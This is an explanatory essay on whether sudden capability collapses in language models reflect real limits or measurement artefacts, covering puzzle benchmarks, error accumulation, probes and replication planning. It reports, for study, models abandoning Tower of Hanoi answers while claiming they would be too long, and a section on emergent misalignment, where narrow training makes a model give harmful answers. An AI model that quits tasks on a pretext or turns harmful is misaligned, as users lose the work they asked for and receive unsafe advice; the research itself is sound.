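Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. Most of the dispute concerns two of them. In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

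Each model gave 25 responses per puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per response. A program carried out the listed moves and failed any response that contained an illegal one. The models began to fail Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks, and most failed River Crossing from three pairs. Near the collapse, the models also wrote less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

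### Puzzles with no solution

The boat in River Crossing had two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for larger groups. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that a three-seat boat can't carry more than five pairs across under the puzzle's rules. Every response to a puzzle with six or more pairs would therefore count as a failure, even one that correctly called the puzzle impossible.

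The collapse came at three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips, so the impossible puzzles can't explain where it occurred. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs and kept their conclusion. Rare errors that add up over many moves are also unlikely to explain the collapse. To fail 95% of 11-move puzzles through independent errors, a model would need to get about a quarter of its moves wrong, and the same models often made dozens of correct moves in a row in Tower of Hanoi.

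*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and running ten trials per setting. A puzzle with a *k*-seat boat is solvable if *k* is at least 4 or if there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs. Gemini reliably solved the puzzles with two-seat and four-seat boats, including one with 100 pairs. It did worst on puzzles with a three-seat boat and four or five pairs.

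The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle requires little planning with a four-seat boat. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 trips without separating an actor from their agent. The result does show that a long answer doesn't have to cause failure. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, because five pairs in a three-seat boat are harder than 100 in a four-seat boat. In the original series, the boat changed size between three and four pairs, so that step on the horizontal axis changed both the number of pairs and the number of seats.

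Gemini's success with the two-seat boat suggests that the failures at three pairs came from the particular models Shojaee and colleagues tested. They suggest, as a possible reason, that River Crossing solutions may be rare in the models' training data.

### Running out of room

Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table shows how many tokens it takes to list the moves in two formats. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move for the compact format that Shojaee and colleagues used. Writing each move as a sentence takes about 25 tokens per move for Claude models.

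| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Tokens at 25 per move | Chance of no errors if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 6,375 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 25,575 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 102,375 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 204,775 | 0.03% |

At 10 tokens per move, 12 disks is the most that an answer can cover within 64,000 tokens. Lawsen first assumed that the models also wrote out the whole list of moves at every step of their working, which would have used up the limit at six or seven disks. After readers objected that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the calculation and conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit.

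Shojaee and colleagues replied by pointing to where the first wrong move occurred. With ten disks, it typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, and with eight disks, at around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that has written 100 moves has used only a small part of its output limit. They also dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Lawsen's revised argument was that the models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. In another person's rerun, one model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six models 30 Tower of Hanoi puzzles at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks, and had another model search the working for statements that the answer would be too long to write. The table gives the share of each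 model's failures that the researchers attributed to giving up for this reason.

| Model | Failures from giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Two models' accuracy can therefore fall along similar curves for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, the models that mostly gave up, were also the main models in the original study.

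These shares are rough because, compared with human readers, the judging model wrongly flagged 21% of the responses without such a statement and missed 20% of those with one. Igbinedion and colleagues also say that every answer fitted within the models' limits, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. At about 25 tokens per move, a Claude model needs roughly 102,000 tokens for 12 disks, and its limit was 64,000, so a Claude model that gave up at 12 disks for lack of room was right.

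A better test is to reduce the giving up and see whether the collapse moves. Igbinedion and colleagues trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose working never mentioned a lack of room. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of statements about a lack of room fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two of 30 puzzles, up from one. With five disks, it solved 25, up from 23. For this model, at least, giving up does not seem to be the main reason for the collapse.

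### Slips that add up

The last column of the Tower of Hanoi table is based on a model that gets 99.9% of moves right at every size, with independent errors. Its success rate still follows *p*^*L*, but the curve is steeper because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, *L*. Whatever the accuracy per move, the success rate falls from 90% to 10% when the number of moves grows by a factor of 22, which takes only about 4.5 more disks.

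Accumulating slips would also produce the early first errors that count as evidence against a token limit. A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong makes its first error at about move 100, on average, in any long puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues found it surprising that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could fail before move 50 with 12 disks but get past move 100 with 10. At a 1% error rate, the first error comes before move 50 in 39% of long responses and after move 100 in 37%, so individual responses like these are not surprising.

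A constant error rate could also explain the drop to zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. If its error rate stayed the same, it would solve about 3% of the nine-disk puzzles, and a set of 25 responses would contain no successes 43% of the time.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, separated the number of moves from the number of disks. Their puzzle always had ten disks, and they asked for only the first *c* moves. They relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not help, and they gave the model a simple rule: write the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counting from the right, shows which disk to move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it uses the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still fell as *c* increased for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, although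 the models no longer had to find a strategy.

They explain the decline with a theory in which small errors in a model's attention to earlier tokens add up, and an answer goes wrong when the total passes a limit. Their formula for the accuracy is equivalent to

accuracy = P(χ²_*q* < *q*/(*rc*²))

where χ²_*q* is the sum of *q* squared standard normal variables, *r* is a noise rate, and *q* is roughly the number of different directions an error can take. When *q* is 2, this becomes 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)), and accuracy falls from 90% to 10% when the number of moves grows by a factor of 4.7. If complete puzzles follow the same curve, that is little more than two extra disks. The theory contains an internal limit, but the response curve it predicts is smooth.

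The formula fits most of Raju and Netrapalli's 200,000 responses closely, while a formula that assumes independent errors does not. This is good evidence that a smooth decline can produce the collapse, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a version of the theory with a different exponent fits about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until they made the model follow a fixed method.

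When Shojaee and colleagues set the temperature to zero, DeepSeek-R1's collapse moved from nine disks to eight, so random sampling is not the cause. But a model that gives the highest probability to a wrong move will still write it at temperature zero, so slips can still accumulate. Giving the models an algorithm made little difference in Tower of Hanoi or in Checker Jumping, where the model has to swap two rows of checkers. The Checker Jumping test is less convincing, because the algorithm was a trial-and-error search that can take far more steps than the solution itself. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps, while Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to accumulated noise, and neither explanation requires the models to have trouble finding a strategy.

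### Shorter answers and outside help

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split Tower of Hanoi into parts, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves and then starting a new prompt from the resulting position. The model still failed from about eight disks, so the length of a single response was not the problem. The test can't rule out accumulating errors, because a wrong move in any part still makes the whole solution wrong. With only ten trials, the true success rate could also be as high as 26% even if all ten fail.

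When two copies of the model took turns, failures began at four disks. The copies often cycled through legal moves without getting closer to the goal. The puzzle and model were the same as before, but the change in procedure had roughly halved the number of disks at which failures began.

Lawsen changed the form of the answer by asking for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. Writing a short program avoids the output limit and the accumulation of slips, but it is a different task. The standard Tower of Hanoi program is a common textbook exercise that the models had probably seen in training. A model that can write it knows the method but may still be unable to carry out thousands of moves without a mistake.

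*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a language model, with enough support, completed more than a million steps of Tower of Hanoi without an error. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves, so a system with independent errors would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of success. The collapse near eight disks therefore isn't inherent in the puzzle.

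Newer models do better at Tower of Hanoi but still collapse on related tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a sample of Tower of Hanoi problems alone and 91% with a planning method. These averages cover several sizes, so they don't locate a switch point. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found collapses across several families of puzzles, even with large token budgets. Models often kept solving Tower of Hanoi at larger sizes than the other puzzles because its solution repeats a simple pattern.

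*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models, Sol and Opus, on problems built from circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, each model solved 3 of 100 problems at depth 127. At depth 255, Sol solved one and Opus none. All of these requests finished normally, so technical failures can't explain the result. When the models could run code, accuracy was 88% over 50 problems. The experiment used too few shallow problems to show where the decline begins.

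Shojaee and colleagues object to tool use because they want to measure reasoning without outside help, which is reasonable for their claim. But a company whose model can run code needs to know where the model fails with code, and knowing where it collapses without code is of little use for that.

### A transition that came from the probe

A measuring procedure can create a sharp boundary even when its calculations are correct. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) placed tokens in a ring and had a language model rewrite them repeatedly. Each sweep visits every position in random order and replaces its token with one the model chooses based on only a few neighbouring tokens.

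Vera Zúñiga ran two rings that differed in one token and used the same random numbers for both. Identical rings stay identical under this procedure, so any later difference comes from the changed token. The difference can spread round the ring above a certain temperature and dies out below it. That temperature is between 0.4343 and 0.4391, and the measurements matched the pattern of a well-known phase transition in physics.

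The two rings become the same at low temperature because newline tokens, which start a new line of text, replace nearly everything else, including the single changed token. At a temperature of 0.02, newlines held 81 of the 96 positions. The model almost always picks the most likely token at such a low temperature, and next to newlines that is usually another newline. Once newlines have spread, little can replace them, a state mathematicians call an attracting fixed point. At the measured transition temperature, newlines filled 52% of the ring.

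Vera Zúñiga then changed either the set-up or the model. The table gives the share of the ring filled by the most common token at a temperature of 0.02, when the model takes two neighbouring positions as input.

| Set-up | Model | Share of the most common token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Pythia-410m | 74% |
| With a marker for the start of a text | Pythia-410m | 24% |
| Original | GPT-2 medium | 15% |
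| Filling in a missing token from both sides | Two models trained for this task | 10% and 11% |

The start marker changes none of the model's weights, yet it removes most of the collapse. Widening the model's window on the ring from two positions to three also makes the collapse almost disappear. The transition also has no counterpart in ordinary text generation, where a model never goes back to rewrite a token. When Vera Zúñiga changed one token in ordinary generated text, the difference persisted in all 32 trials for each of three models.

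The general test has two parts. A researcher first keeps the model fixed and changes the set-up, then keeps the set-up fixed and changes the model. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the switch point with set-up *i* and model *j*, then

*s*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *g*ᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is the effect of the set-up, *b*ⱼ is the effect of the model, and *g*ᵢⱼ is the part that depends on the particular combination. If the *a* values are large and the others are small, the set-up determines the location of the boundary. If the *b* values dominate, the model does. When *g* is large, the boundary belongs to the combination, and neither part alone explains it.

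Vera Zúñiga concludes that the transition is a property of the probe and is not evidence about any language model. That goes a little too far, because GPT-2 medium did not collapse in the set-up in which Pythia-410m did, so the model matters as well. The evidence does rule out the more interesting claim that language models in general have a phase transition at this temperature.

The same probe can also measure something about a model. Vera Zúñiga kept the set-up fixed and tested several checkpoints of Pythia-410m. The growth rate of differences between the two rings rose from −0.02 at step 256 to 0.07 at step 512 and 0.19 at step 1,000. Only the weights had changed, so the change of sign comes from the model. The growth rate is much less useful for comparing finished models, because it varied by only 0.05 across ten of them and their order changed with new random seeds.

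The two-part test also applies to the puzzles. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained two small models on the same block-stacking puzzles with one to seven blocks, then tested both on larger ones. A T5 model solved 84%, 84% and 75% of puzzles with eight, nine and ten blocks. A GPT-2 model solved over 20% of new puzzles at the training sizes but none of the larger ones. T5 did not collapse on the same puzzles under the same scoring, so neither the puzzles nor the scoring makes a collapse inevitable. GPT-2's boundary also falls where the training sizes end. Training it on puzzles with up to five blocks, and then on puzzles with up to nine, would show whether the boundary moves with the training sizes.

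### Realignment and the length of answers

Differences between two sets of training data can make a change look sudden. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour during such training, and a matching change inside the model. Other researchers found that a small amount of good data could reverse the misalignment.

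Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. They alternated the answers in two orders, risky-safe-risky and safe-risky-safe. To measure misalignment, they collected 50 responses to each of eight harmless questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

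They reproduced the misalignment, and the share of misaligned answers rose steeply once training on the risky answers began. At first the reversal looked even more striking, because misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples. The model then stayed aligned through another round of risky training, as if the safe examples had protected it.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so 40 safe examples gave the model more tokens to train on than 40 risky ones. A model that learns to write longer answers may also get different scores from the judge. Rao and colleagues report that when they matched the lengths and repeated the training, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the second round of risky training could now misalign the model again.

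Rao and colleagues' description of the matched data concentrates on the return of misalignment, though they still mention a trend of realignment in the caption to their plot. It is therefore fairly clear that the lasting protection was an artefact of answer length, but less clear how much slower realignment became.

The internal change also failed to hold up, though the test was weak. Turner and colleagues tracked the direction in which training moved a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They measured the cosine of the angle between *v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ and *v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ, where *v*ₜ is the adapter at step *t*. The cosine is −1 when the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 when it reverses direction. Rao and colleagues saw one spike near step 200 in the first round of training and many irregular peaks in later rounds. They report no link between the spike and misalignment, but the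 misalignment results they cite are from a larger adapter than the one with the spike.

The sudden onset needs a similar check. The cut-offs at 30 and 50 turn scores into a yes-or-no result, so a gradual fall in average alignment from 40 to 20 could look like a jump. The judge's original scores would show whether the change was sudden. Rao and colleagues also tested the model only at every 25th step, so a rise between two tests could be instantaneous or take up to 25 steps.

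### Three checks before blaming the model

A **solvability check** tests whether a correct answer exists at every level. For small puzzles, a program can search every possible position, as Mannem and colleagues did to find the shortest solution to each of their puzzles. Such a search would have flagged the six-pair crossings as unsolvable before anyone tested a model. The researcher should also check for trivial cases. In Mannem and colleagues' Checker Jumping results, the models solved 1.1% of the validation puzzles, all of which started in their goal position.

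The instructions should also match what the scorer checks. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asked for the shortest way to rearrange the blocks, while the scorer accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a problem that can be much harder than the one it was scored on. The prompt in the revised paper does not ask for the shortest solution.

An **output-limit check** tests whether a correct answer and its working fit within the model's token limit. The researcher writes out a correct answer at the highest level in the required format, counts its tokens with the model's own tokeniser, and adds a realistic amount for the working. Under Igbinedion and colleagues' limits, a 12-disk answer from DeepSeek-R1 at 13 tokens per move takes about 53,000 of its 60,000 tokens, which leaves fewer than 7,000 for the working. If space is tight, the researcher can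 raise the limit, shorten the format or drop the level.

A **known-answer check** replaces the model with something whose behaviour is known. In the ticket example, a short script could "book" at every fare and repeat the price in its confirmation. The faulty counting program would then count no bookings from €100 upwards, exposing the error. For Tower of Hanoi, one simulated player could always move correctly and another could make errors at a constant rate. The scorer should give the first player a perfect result at every size. If the second player's scores also collapse steeply, a steep collapse in a model's scores is not evidence that its error rate changes.

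The check has to be able to fail. Vera Zúñiga first tested the ring procedure on a simple physical model whose behaviour can be predicted exactly. The results matched the prediction at all six settings where it should hold, and there were 16 mismatches at a seventh setting where it should not. Known inputs also expose mistakes in the analysis. One of Zúñiga's programs gave a correlation of 0.83 between a growth rate and a quantity that was zero in all 24 measurements, because it ranked tied values by their order in the file.

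Passing a known-answer check doesn't prove that the model produces the boundary. Vera Zúñiga's procedure calculated the ring's behaviour correctly, and the newline transition appeared anyway. The check also covers only the conditions in which the researcher runs it. Vera Zúñiga had to retract an early conclusion because it relied on a check with 512 positions and 200 sweeps, while the experiment used 96 positions and 40 sweeps.

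| Sign of an artefact | Check | Result that would clear the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The rules change at the boundary, or no correct answer exists beyond it | Solve every level by computer and keep the rules fixed | The model still fails at levels that have a solution under the same rules |
| Correct answers come close to the output limit, or responses mention their length | Count the tokens, read the failures, and raise the limit or split the task | Failures are real errors and stay at the same level when there is ample room |
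| One slip spoils an answer that gets longer at each level | Measure errors per step, and vary the length with the size fixed | The error rate per step itself changes sharply at the boundary |
| The answer format or number of digits changes at the boundary | Give the scorer known correct and incorrect answers at every level | The scorer labels them correctly on both sides |
| Nearly all outputs on one side are the same token or stock phrase | Read the raw outputs and make a small change to the set-up | The boundary remains when the repeated output disappears |
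| The boundary appears with only one measuring procedure | Change the set-up with the model fixed, then the model with the set-up fixed | The boundary stays when the set-up changes and moves only with the model |
| The boundary falls where the training examples end | Train on a different range of levels | The boundary stays at the same level |
| Two training sets differ in length or style as well as content | Match them on those features and retrain | The change is as fast and as lasting as before |
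| The boundary depends on a pass mark | Plot the original scores and try other pass marks | The original scores also change sharply at that level |
| The level affects how the computer stores or rounds numbers | Repeat the calculation with more precise arithmetic | The location does not move |

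## Planning a replication and deciding whether the threshold held

A researcher who repeats the train-ticket experiment and finds a switch at €103 instead of €95 could call the result either a success or a failure. To avoid deciding after seeing the result, the researcher can pre-register the repeat by writing down the hypotheses, methods and pass criteria in a dated file before collecting any data.

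### Writing the pass criteria

The plan starts by identifying whether the claim under test is about change, location or sharpness, since each needs its own criterion. The table gives possible criteria for a repeat of the ticket experiment, all based on 90% confidence intervals.

| Claim | Quantity | Held if the whole interval is | Failed if the whole interval is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Drop in the booking rate from the two lowest fares to the two highest | above 20 points | below 20 points |
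| Location | Difference from the original switch point | between −€10 and €10 | outside that range |
| Sharpness | Transition width | below €20 | above €20 |

Any other result is undecided. Under these rules, the "Sharp, later" run from the first ticket table fails on location, and "Gradual, same place" fails only on sharpness.

The plan also fixes the levels, the wordings, the scoring program and the exclusions. It should state how to count refusals and cut-off responses, which curve to fit, and what to report if complete separation leaves the slope without a finite estimate. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) also fixed the sentence it would publish under each possible verdict.

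Where the researcher keeps the plan affects how much an outsider can trust it. Fukushima recorded the time and a digital fingerprint of each prediction file in the project's repository, and *The Quine Test* (2026) also relied on version-control timestamps. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) used the Open Science Framework, an outside registry, so readers don't have to rely on the researchers' own records.

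A criterion can be too strict to be useful. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) required an effect to reach significance in all nine of its training conditions. If each independent test had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, all nine would detect it only 39% of the time.

A criterion based on a ratio can also mislead when the baseline changes. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* set a rule for repeating its findings on a new model, Kimi-K3. A prompt's effect would count as materially different if the ratio of reasoning tokens to the baseline differed by more than 30% from the ratios for both earlier Kimi models. Asking for several approaches multiplied Kimi-K3's reasoning tokens by 16.6, so that effect counted as materially different. But Kimi-K3 used only 55 reasoning tokens at baseline, compared with 351 and 195 for the earlier models. It wasted fewer tokens in absolute terms,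 and every effect kept its direction. A threshold criterion such as "the rate falls to half its starting value" has the same weakness, because it depends on the starting rate.

### Comparing two switch points

Suppose the original experiment puts the switch at 5.0 on a ten-level scale, with a standard error of 0.4, and an independent repeat puts it at 5.9, with a standard error of 0.5. The difference is 0.9, and its standard error is

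√(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.64

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 2.2 levels. Because it includes both zero and a shift of two whole levels, the data do not show whether the switch point moved.

Checking whether the two 95% intervals overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation. With these standard errors, the intervals overlap unless the estimates differ by more than 1.76, but a difference of 1.26 is already significant.

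To show agreement, the researcher needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would still count as the same threshold. If *d* is the difference, SE its standard error and *m* the margin, the usual test requires both

*d* − 1.645 SE > −*m* and *d* + 1.645 SE < *m*

The 90% interval must therefore lie entirely within the margin. It is a 90% interval because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. Here it runs from −0.2 to 2.0, so the repeat does not show agreement within one level. No result could have shown it, because even if both experiments had found exactly 5.0, the interval would have been ±1.05, which extends beyond the margin.

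A larger repeat would help only up to a point, because the original estimate is also uncertain. Even with unlimited data in the repeat and no true shift, the chance of showing agreement within one level would be about 61%. If the original estimate of the switch is imprecise, someone who wants to confirm its location may have to run the original condition again.

The margin should depend on how the result will be used. A company that sets fares in steps of €10 can ignore a shift of €3. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) used margins of half the observed standard deviation in its exploratory tests of AI evaluators. For a switch point, such a margin would widen with noisier data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) derived a fixed margin of 0.05 from development data before scoring its test data, so noise in the test could not widen it.

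A *prediction interval* gives the range in which a repeat should fall if nothing has changed. For the example, it is 5.0 ± 1.96 × 0.64, or 3.7 to 6.3, so a repeat result of 5.9 is unsurprising. The original confidence interval, 4.2 to 5.8, is too narrow for this purpose because it describes uncertainty about the true switch point and leaves out the error in the repeat. If the switch point were unchanged, a repeat of this precision would fall inside that interval only 78% of the time.

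The prediction interval must also account for any conditions that changed. Suppose each experiment used one wording, and switch points vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.8 levels. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.41 + 2 × 0.64) = 1.3, and the prediction interval runs from 2.5 to 7.5. A repeat can fall within such a wide interval and still provide little support for the original location.

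Using the same wordings in both experiments can remove much of this variation. In the earlier ticket example, the switch points for ten wordings had a standard deviation of €9, and each switch point had a standard error of €3. If the repeat uses ten new wordings, the difference between the two experiments' average switch points has a standard error of about €4. If it uses the same ten and you compare the two results for each wording, the standard error is about €1.30, provided each wording shifts the switch point by the same amount in both experiments. This comparison covers only those ten wordings.

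#### Why "significant in both" is a poor test

Two significant results can both support a change but place it at different points, even though researchers often say that a finding replicated if it was significant both times. The original ticket run and "Sharp, later" both show a highly significant drop in bookings, but their switch points are €20 apart.

The rule also fails too often when the effect is real. Two studies with 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect) both reach significance only 64% of the time. If the first result was barely significant and its estimate was exactly right, a repeat of the same size has about a 50% chance of reaching significance.

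For example, *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) studied how models respond when users push them. In scenes involving refusals, Meta's models wrote notes at a rate of 0.46, compared with 0.23 for the whole panel. The difference was about the same size as the one seen before, but with only four Meta models the *p*-value was 0.077. The study called the result "suggestive", which is more accurate than calling it a failed replication.

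### Placing the levels

In the pain data, most of the information about where the switch occurred came from responses near it. Responses give the most information about the slope at levels where the behaviour occurs about 8% or 92% of the time. A repeat should therefore have more levels near the expected switch than the original did.

Suppose the true ticket curve switches at €95 and has a width of €20. The table compares three ways of allocating 500 responses, with 50 at each fare.

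| Fares tested | Standard error of the switch point |
|---|---|
| €50 to €140 in steps of €10 | €0.96 |
| €50, 70, 80, 85, 90, 100, 105, 110, 120 and 140 | €0.81 |
| €86 to €104 in steps of €2 | €0.48 |

The third design, which looks best, works only if the original location is nearly right. If the switch has moved to €115, the model still books 92% of the time at €104, the highest fare tested, so the researcher would have to extrapolate to find the switch. Without fares at the ends of the range, the researcher also can't check whether the model goes from booking nearly always to nearly never, or whether bookings recover at high fares. The second design is a reasonable compromise.

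Researchers who don't trust the reported location of the threshold can first test widely spaced levels, then add levels inside the interval that brackets the threshold, following a rule written in advance. Fukushima did this in the experiment with groups of model copies.

The levels tested also have to suit the pass criterion. Fukushima had predicted a threshold at 0.435 ± 0.03 on a parameter that rises as each copy reads fewer messages. The criterion was that, above that value, groups that started mostly wrong would end in a wrong consensus less than 20% of the time. Fukushima tested six values, most of them close to the prediction: 0.20, 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.55 and 1.00.

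The prediction described where groups would settle if they talked indefinitely, but the runs lasted eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds with the original equations, the rate was still 67% at 0.45 and fell below 20% only at 0.63. The experiment would have failed the criterion near 0.435 even if the theory and all its inputs had been right. It also tested no values between 0.55 and 1.00, where the simulated crossing lay. Running that simulation before fixing the plan would have revealed both problems.

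### Choosing the numbers by simulation

A formula can give a first estimate of how many wordings a repeat needs. The table gives the approximate chance of showing agreement within €10, assuming that the original ticket experiment used ten wordings, the repeat uses different ones, and the standard deviation is the €9 from above.

| Wordings in the repeat | If the true switch point has not moved | If it has moved by €5 |
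|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 18% |
| 10 | 60% | 33% |
| 20 | 78% | 41% |
| 40 | 87% | 47% |
| Unlimited | 94% | 54% |

The researcher needs about 23 wordings for an 80% chance of showing agreement if the switch hasn't moved. If it has moved by €5, which is within the margin, the chance is only about 50% even with an unlimited number of wordings.

Sample-size formulas become unreliable when responses are related or the pass rule has several parts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports needing 796 observations per condition to detect a difference between 50% and 57%. That calculation assumed independent observations, but the study's design included repeated responses to the same prompts, so the paper uses the number only as a rough guide.

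Simulation handles these complications. The researcher

1. chooses a plausible switch point, transition width, rate of stray answers and amount of variation between wordings and training runs;
2. generates a complete data set with the planned levels, wordings, samples and runs;
3. applies the full analysis, including exclusions and pass criteria;
4. repeats this about 1,000 times and records how often each claim holds, fails or stays undecided;
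5. changes the numbers of wordings, samples and runs until the undecided share is acceptably small.

The simulation should include cases where the claim is false as well as cases where it is true. For a sharpness claim, the researcher would generate data from a gradual curve and check how often those data pass the planned test. If they pass 30% of the time, the plan can't reliably distinguish a sharp threshold from a gradual change, however many responses it uses.

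The assumed values often come from a small pilot, which may exaggerate the effect. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) therefore simulated weaker effects too, keeping the pilot's topics and their statements. Reaching 80% power took 608 attacks on those statements if the true effect was three quarters of the pilot's, and 1,216 if it was half. None of the sample sizes it tried reached 80% power if the true effect was a quarter of the pilot's.

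That study set a target of 650 attacks and used a significance level of 0.05 in its simulation, but its reported analyses used 0.01. For a simple test, a sample that gives 80% power at 0.05 gives only about 59% at 0.01. The simulation has to use the same decision rule that the researcher will apply to the data.

When the inputs to a power simulation are guesses, the simulation needs to be run with a range of values. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for asking models the same question repeatedly, simulated between 3 and 40 repeats and varied the assumed average and spread of the results. It used 200 simulated data sets for each combination, so a power estimate of 80% is uncertain by about 5 or 6 percentage points. Using 1,000 data sets would reduce that to about 2.5 points.

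### Running the experiment and reporting every cell

The researcher should test the levels in random order. If they test all the low fares first and the company updates the model halfway through, the update could produce a false threshold. The plan should also set when data collection stops, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping when a threshold appears is another way of searching for one.

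A replication plan can allow for unavoidable technical changes. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* permitted one change of graphics card and driver before its first replication query. Any later change would stop the run.

The report should then give the count for every cell, meaning every combination of level, wording, model and training run. Readers can use the counts to fit a different curve or check whether one wording causes the whole effect, which they can't do with only an average or a verdict. The report should also list any cells that failed for technical reasons and explain what went wrong.

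*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels its results as pilot, pre-registered or exploratory, and has a separate label for analyses that were added later but whose rule for interpreting them was written before the result. It also reports inconclusive results. One gain of 6.4 points missed its preset bar of 8.25 and is labelled "unclear", and another test is labelled "unscorable" because a sanity check failed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) has a useful rule that when a clear trend misses its threshold, the report gives both the failed test and the size of the trend.

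### Three compressed models

In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested whether a threshold recurs across models. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits per number to save memory. Prejzner tested three Polish-focused models at six precisions on 67 tasks, most of which required the model to answer a Polish request by calling weather tools in the right order. Bielik-Minitron 7B's developers derived it from the base version of the larger Bielik 11B, while PLLuM 8B comes from a different family. The table gives the share of tasks each model passed at temperature zero.

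| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.746 | 0.537 | 0.716 | 0.045 |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.522 | 0.507 | 0.463 | 0.149 |
| PLLuM 8B | 0.194 | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.015 |

All three models have their largest drop between 3-bit and 2-bit. Prejzner used McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose result changed. For Bielik 11B, 46 tasks passed only at 3-bit and one only at 2-bit. The counts were 21 and 0 for the 7B model and 14 and 0 for PLLuM, and every *p*-value was below 0.001. The drops remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five gaps between precisions, and also when Prejzner removed 20 tasks that formed near-duplicate pairs.

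The usual definition of a switch point, where the pass rate crosses one half, does not work here. The 7B model's pass rate crosses one half twice, between 6-bit and 5-bit and again between 4-bit and 3-bit, and PLLuM's is always below it. If the cutoff is instead half of each model's own 8-bit pass rate, all three models switch between 3-bit and 2-bit. But PLLuM passed 7 tasks at 5-bit, and one fewer would have put it below that cutoff there too. Prejzner's claim is about where the largest lasting drop occurs, so anyone replicating it should write down that definition in advance.

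The evidence that the threshold is sharp is weaker. Prejzner tested nothing between the 3-bit and 2-bit versions, so the data place the threshold somewhere between them but cannot show whether performance drops suddenly there.

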